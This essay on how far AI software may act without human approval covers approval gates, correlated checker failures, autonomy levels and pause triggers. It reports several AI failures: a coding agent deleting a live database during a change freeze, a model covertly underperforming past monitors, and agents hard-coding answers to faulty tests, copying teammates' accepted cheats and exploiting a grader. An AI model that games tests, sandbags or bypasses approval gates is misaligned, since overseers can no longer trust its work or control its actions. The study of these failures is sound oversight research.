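At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Google DeepMind, developers handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April, but about 88% still needed human work. These figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). A person checked every change before release, including the 11.9%. The 88% describes how DeepMind works now and doesn't measure how many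 of those changes software could have handled safely alone.

### Rules for skipping human approval

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any rule that lets an organisation skip human approval for some changes must declare which cases it applies to, what the automated checks cover, which failures they don't look for, and how to undo the change.

One example is a rule that automatically accepts changes to documentation if every changed file is on an approved list and the other checks pass. Changes to logins, encryption, outside software components or privileged release scripts always go to a person. A record of agreement with past reviewers isn't enough to authorise a new rule.

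A separate program, the commit adapter, enforces all this. It alone holds the credentials for the final action, such as publishing a page. Before acting, it checks a permanent ledger for a decision by a person or an authorised rule. It then confirms that the decision covers this exact version of the change, the policy in force, and the steps the software took.

Without such an arrangement, a rejection may have no effect. Many coding agents can reach the user's own credentials, so they could skip the gate and act directly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly calls a gate effective only if a rejection changes what the system can do next. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The company responded by separating test data from live data and improving recovery, which was wiser than writing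 a firmer instruction.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed public records to see how many reviews their design would have skipped. The software skipped a review if a person had already decided a matching case or if a rule applied.

| Work | Recorded cases | Reviews skipped | Share of skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by AI agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | About 1% |
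| Wikipedia translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | About 38% |

The documentation rule did well but covered few cases. The translation rule did badly. It accepted short passages on low-risk subjects if they used the right glossary terms and kept the structure of the original, but human translators had changed about 63% of the passages it accepted. Some of these changes may have been a matter of taste, so 63% isn't an error rate. However, translators had often corrected fluency and word order, which the rule didn't check.

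The ledger identified the rule responsible, so an operator could switch off only that rule. The ledger can show that someone or something with authority made a decision, but not that the decision was right. The researchers also worked from old records and haven't compared their design with a live approval system.

### Who checks the checker?

A second model that reviews an agent's code can be wrong, and so can a third model that reviews the second. If every check relies on another model, the chain of reviews has no natural end. It can end with a formal check, an observed outcome or human review of a sample.

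A formal check stops the regress only for the property it covers. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been proved to follow its specification. The proof still assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly. Other tools cover less. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, finds crashes but not silent data leaks.

An observed outcome can serve as a check if errors show up soon enough. The agency could use the new program for 1% of claims and compare the awards with later payroll returns before extending it to the rest. This would reveal many mistakes about income, but not about hardship.

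For hardship, people have to examine a sample. As with the German tax filter, the sample must include cases that the software didn't flag. Someone also has to check these people's work, but each level of checking can be much smaller than the one below. Software could check all 50,000 claims, officers could recheck 300 of them, and a supervisor could add 50 files with planted errors to the officers' work. The checking never produces certainty, and it stops when somebody with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk.

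The tests used to evaluate a checker can be faulty too. Ghanem cites an older AI model that scored 68% on a benchmark for finding security flaws. After researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, the model scored about 3%.

These checks do not show whether the specification matches the law, so Ghanem keeps people in charge of the specification, responsible for the system, and able to halt it. None of these roles requires them to approve individual actions.

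### Why two checkers can be little better than one

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors (0.10 × 0.10) get past both. That share is higher if the checkers tend to miss the same errors.

To calculate it, write 1 when a checker misses an error and 0 when it catches it. The average of this number is p, the share of errors missed, and its variance is p × (1 − p). Both checkers miss an error when the product of their two numbers is 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. For two checkers with the same miss rate, the covariance is the correlation r times the variance, so

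P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches 90% of all errors but only 45 of the 100 that got past the first.

More checkers of the same kind may not help much. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. On half of the errors the checkers always agree, so they all miss the same ones, and on the other half they miss errors independently. The correlation between any two checkers' misses is then 0.5. With three checkers, 5.05% of errors get past all of them, and adding more checkers cannot bring that figure below 5%.

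Correlation doesn't require shared training. Suppose a fifth of errors are hard, and any checker misses 42% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. Two checkers with nothing else in common both miss

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 0.036

or 3.6% of errors, instead of 1%. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs that different teams write from the same specification. Ghanem argues that a shared AI model makes it worse, because code that looks normal to the builder will look normal to the reviewer as well.

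There is some direct evidence that models' failures are correlated. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of one program, using 23 models. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but many of the remaining failures came from the same difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In another 2026 experiment, by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Both experiments tested models writing code rather than reviewing it. As Ghanem acknowledges, nobody has yet measured correlated failure across builder, defender and breaker together.

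Two checkers may miss more errors as a pair even when each becomes more accurate. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. Suppose two checkers improve so that each misses 5% of errors instead of 10%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The share of errors that both miss would then rise from 2.8% to 4.05%. It would rise at any new correlation above about 0.54.

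Buying the second checker from another company is therefore not enough, since both models may have been trained on much of the same public code. An organisation should test both checkers on the same known errors and count how many both miss. It should also prefer checkers that work in different ways. For example, a tool that tracks a program's memory use doesn't rely on a language model's learned patterns of normal code. If one checker is best at the errors the other misses, their misses can even be negatively correlated, and the pair then catches more errors than independent checkers would.

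### What AI checkers catch

AI checkers can be very good at finding specific faults. Ghanem reports that in the final of the US defence agency DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, systems running without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Planted flaws are known in advance, and many software flaws can be detected because they cause a crash. METR's AI reader had similar success at spotting the use of complicated clues.

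Software is less likely to catch deliberately poor work when it looks like honest difficulty. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag covert underperformance by one of its models.

In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 submissions that cheated. The reviewer used the same model as the agents it reviewed, GPT-5.6-Luna, so shared training doesn't always produce shared blind spots. However, these cheats were fairly blatant, and a reviewer that rejected everything would also score well on this measure.

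The reviewer correctly rejected the work, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in their team's records used it too.

### How cheating spread among agents

The finding comes from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed it. For an addition task, that test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the addition example, an agent would be cheating if it wrote code to return 5 whenever the input was 2 and 2.

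When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was left out.

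Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

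When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Another is that the record shows them a method that passes the test, which would explain why so many copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labelled "accepted" in the record. In a separate experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

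Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the handover removed most of the difference.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

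Most of the experiments used a single model and a planted cheat, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that found exploits on a shared message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

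Agents that object to cheating need a way to stop it. In a September 2026 Google DeepMind study, an agent found a way to fool an automated grader, and its exploit cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents audited the fake solutions, warned others or complained, but had no tools to stop the exploit.

For Ruth's agency, then, a checker should reject bad work and also remove it from the shared record. Vaid hasn't tested whether removal stops the spread, but recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests would also help with the original fault, an automated check that rewarded wrong answers.

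### Three positions on what software may do alone

People disagree about how far to extend unsupervised oversight. There are at least three positions:

- **Personal approval:** a person answers for every consequential act and judges it before it takes effect.
- **Declared limits:** software may act alone within limits that a person has set in advance.
- **Formal checks:** software may act alone wherever a formal check exists.

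Personal approval is a separate position because it requires a person to judge each act beforehand. A person can also be accountable for an act they never saw, and Ghanem wants a named owner to be accountable even when software acts alone.

| Act | Personal approval | Declared limits | Formal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling on a help page | Software may act if the edit is trivial | Software may act | A person must act, because no formal check covers the wording |
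| Pay a supplier's $400 invoice | A person must approve | Software may pay a known account, below a cap and after a delay | Software may pay if the invoice and account match the records |
| Remove a patient's kidney | A surgeon must decide | A surgeon must decide | A surgeon must decide, unless a check of the paperwork is enough |

An agency can restore a help page in seconds, so having a person approve each spelling correction would waste time. But restoring the text doesn't always undo the harm. If an edit changes an application deadline from 30 May to 30 June, some people will miss the real deadline before anyone notices. The agency could sensibly let software correct spelling but send any change to a date or an amount to a person, because it may not be able to reverse the consequences.

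The formal-check position is too strict for the help page and too lenient for the payment. Software can confirm that the invoice adds up and the account number matches the supplier's record, but the payment will still pass these checks if a fraudster has altered that record. A cap of $500 per payment and $5,000 a day limits the loss, and a 24-hour delay gives someone a chance to stop a transfer that would be hard to recover. A person should review payments to a new account.

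Before a planned kidney removal, a formal check can confirm the patient's identity, the signed consent and which kidney the order names, but not that the patient needs the operation. The removal can't be undone, and the surgeon has time to consider it beforehand. All three positions should therefore leave the decision to a person, but the formal-check position does so only if the check must cover the whole decision.

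Some irreversible medical acts don't need a person's approval at the moment they happen. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds. If it had to wait for a doctor's approval, the patient might die. A doctor decides beforehand to implant the device and chooses the settings that determine when it acts. Trials can show whether patients do better with such a device, so it can meet the verification condition even though nobody can undo a shock.

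Ghanem proposes a rule for software security that treats these cases in much the same way. Software may have full autonomy only if the possible harm is small, the action can be undone automatically and quickly, an independent check exists, and adversaries have little influence over the inputs. If there is time for review, a person should approve anything that is severe or hard to reverse. If there isn't, software may act within set limits, provided that the action is reversible or an independent check exists. Changes to the specification or the limits always need a person. Ghanem did not write the rule for medicine and warns that physical systems would need a separate treatment of consequences.

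Declared limits are the best of the three positions, because they can include formal checks where those help and a person's approval for acts that are severe, irreversible and not urgent. Their main weakness is that people may set them badly. The translation rule had a declared scope and declared checks, but human translators still changed most of what it accepted. Declared limits therefore need evidence from the cases they cover.

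### When to narrow or withdraw autonomy

Jarmak recommends that organisations extend autonomy one step at a time within a class of actions, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. For example, a year of good edits to help pages is not evidence that software will handle payments well.

It should be quicker to take autonomy away than to grant it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI then built new evaluations, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

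Ruth's agency should decide in advance what would trigger a pause or a narrower limit:

- Officers find too many errors in a random sample of accepted claims.
- The checker starts to miss more planted errors.
- The supplier changes the model behind the program or the checker.
- Someone finds a way to manipulate the inputs.
- The agency tries to restore the old version and can't.
- The software acts outside its limits, even if no harm results.
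- Escalations fall sharply for no known reason.

A drop in the number of cases the checker sends to officers is easy to mistake for an improvement. The number will fall if the checker gets better, but also if it stops detecting difficult cases.

Suppose the agency accepts an error rate of 1%, checks a sample of 300 accepted claims a month, and pauses the software if it finds eight or more errors. At a true rate of 1%, it would pause the software needlessly in about one month out of 100. If the rate rose to 5%, the agency would notice within a month about 98% of the time. If the rate rose only to 3%, the agency would miss the increase in about a third of months, so it should also look at several months together.

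The response should match the fault. If the ledger shows that one rule let the errors through, the agency can switch off that rule. If the program and its checkers depend on the same model, and someone may have corrupted it, the agency should stop them all. Ghanem therefore wants the power to halt the system kept outside the models it may have to stop. A simple independent program could trigger the halt, but a person should choose its thresholds and staff should practise using it. The agency could let software narrow its own limits, since a false alarm only creates extra work, but a person should approve widening them again.

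Stopping the software doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. If an update in April made it treat adult sons as separate households, the agency would have to recheck every award made since then to a household like Ruth's.

The agency also needs a way to keep paying people while the software is off. If an officer takes 20 minutes per claim, 50,000 claims need about 16,700 hours of work. An agency that has dismissed most of its officers can't quickly find enough staff for this, and those who remain may be out of practice. It could return to the last version of the software that passed its checks, or keep paying everyone their previous award while officers work through new and disputed claims. If neither is possible, the agency may have to keep using software it knows is faulty, so it should arrange a fallback before it lets the software act alone.
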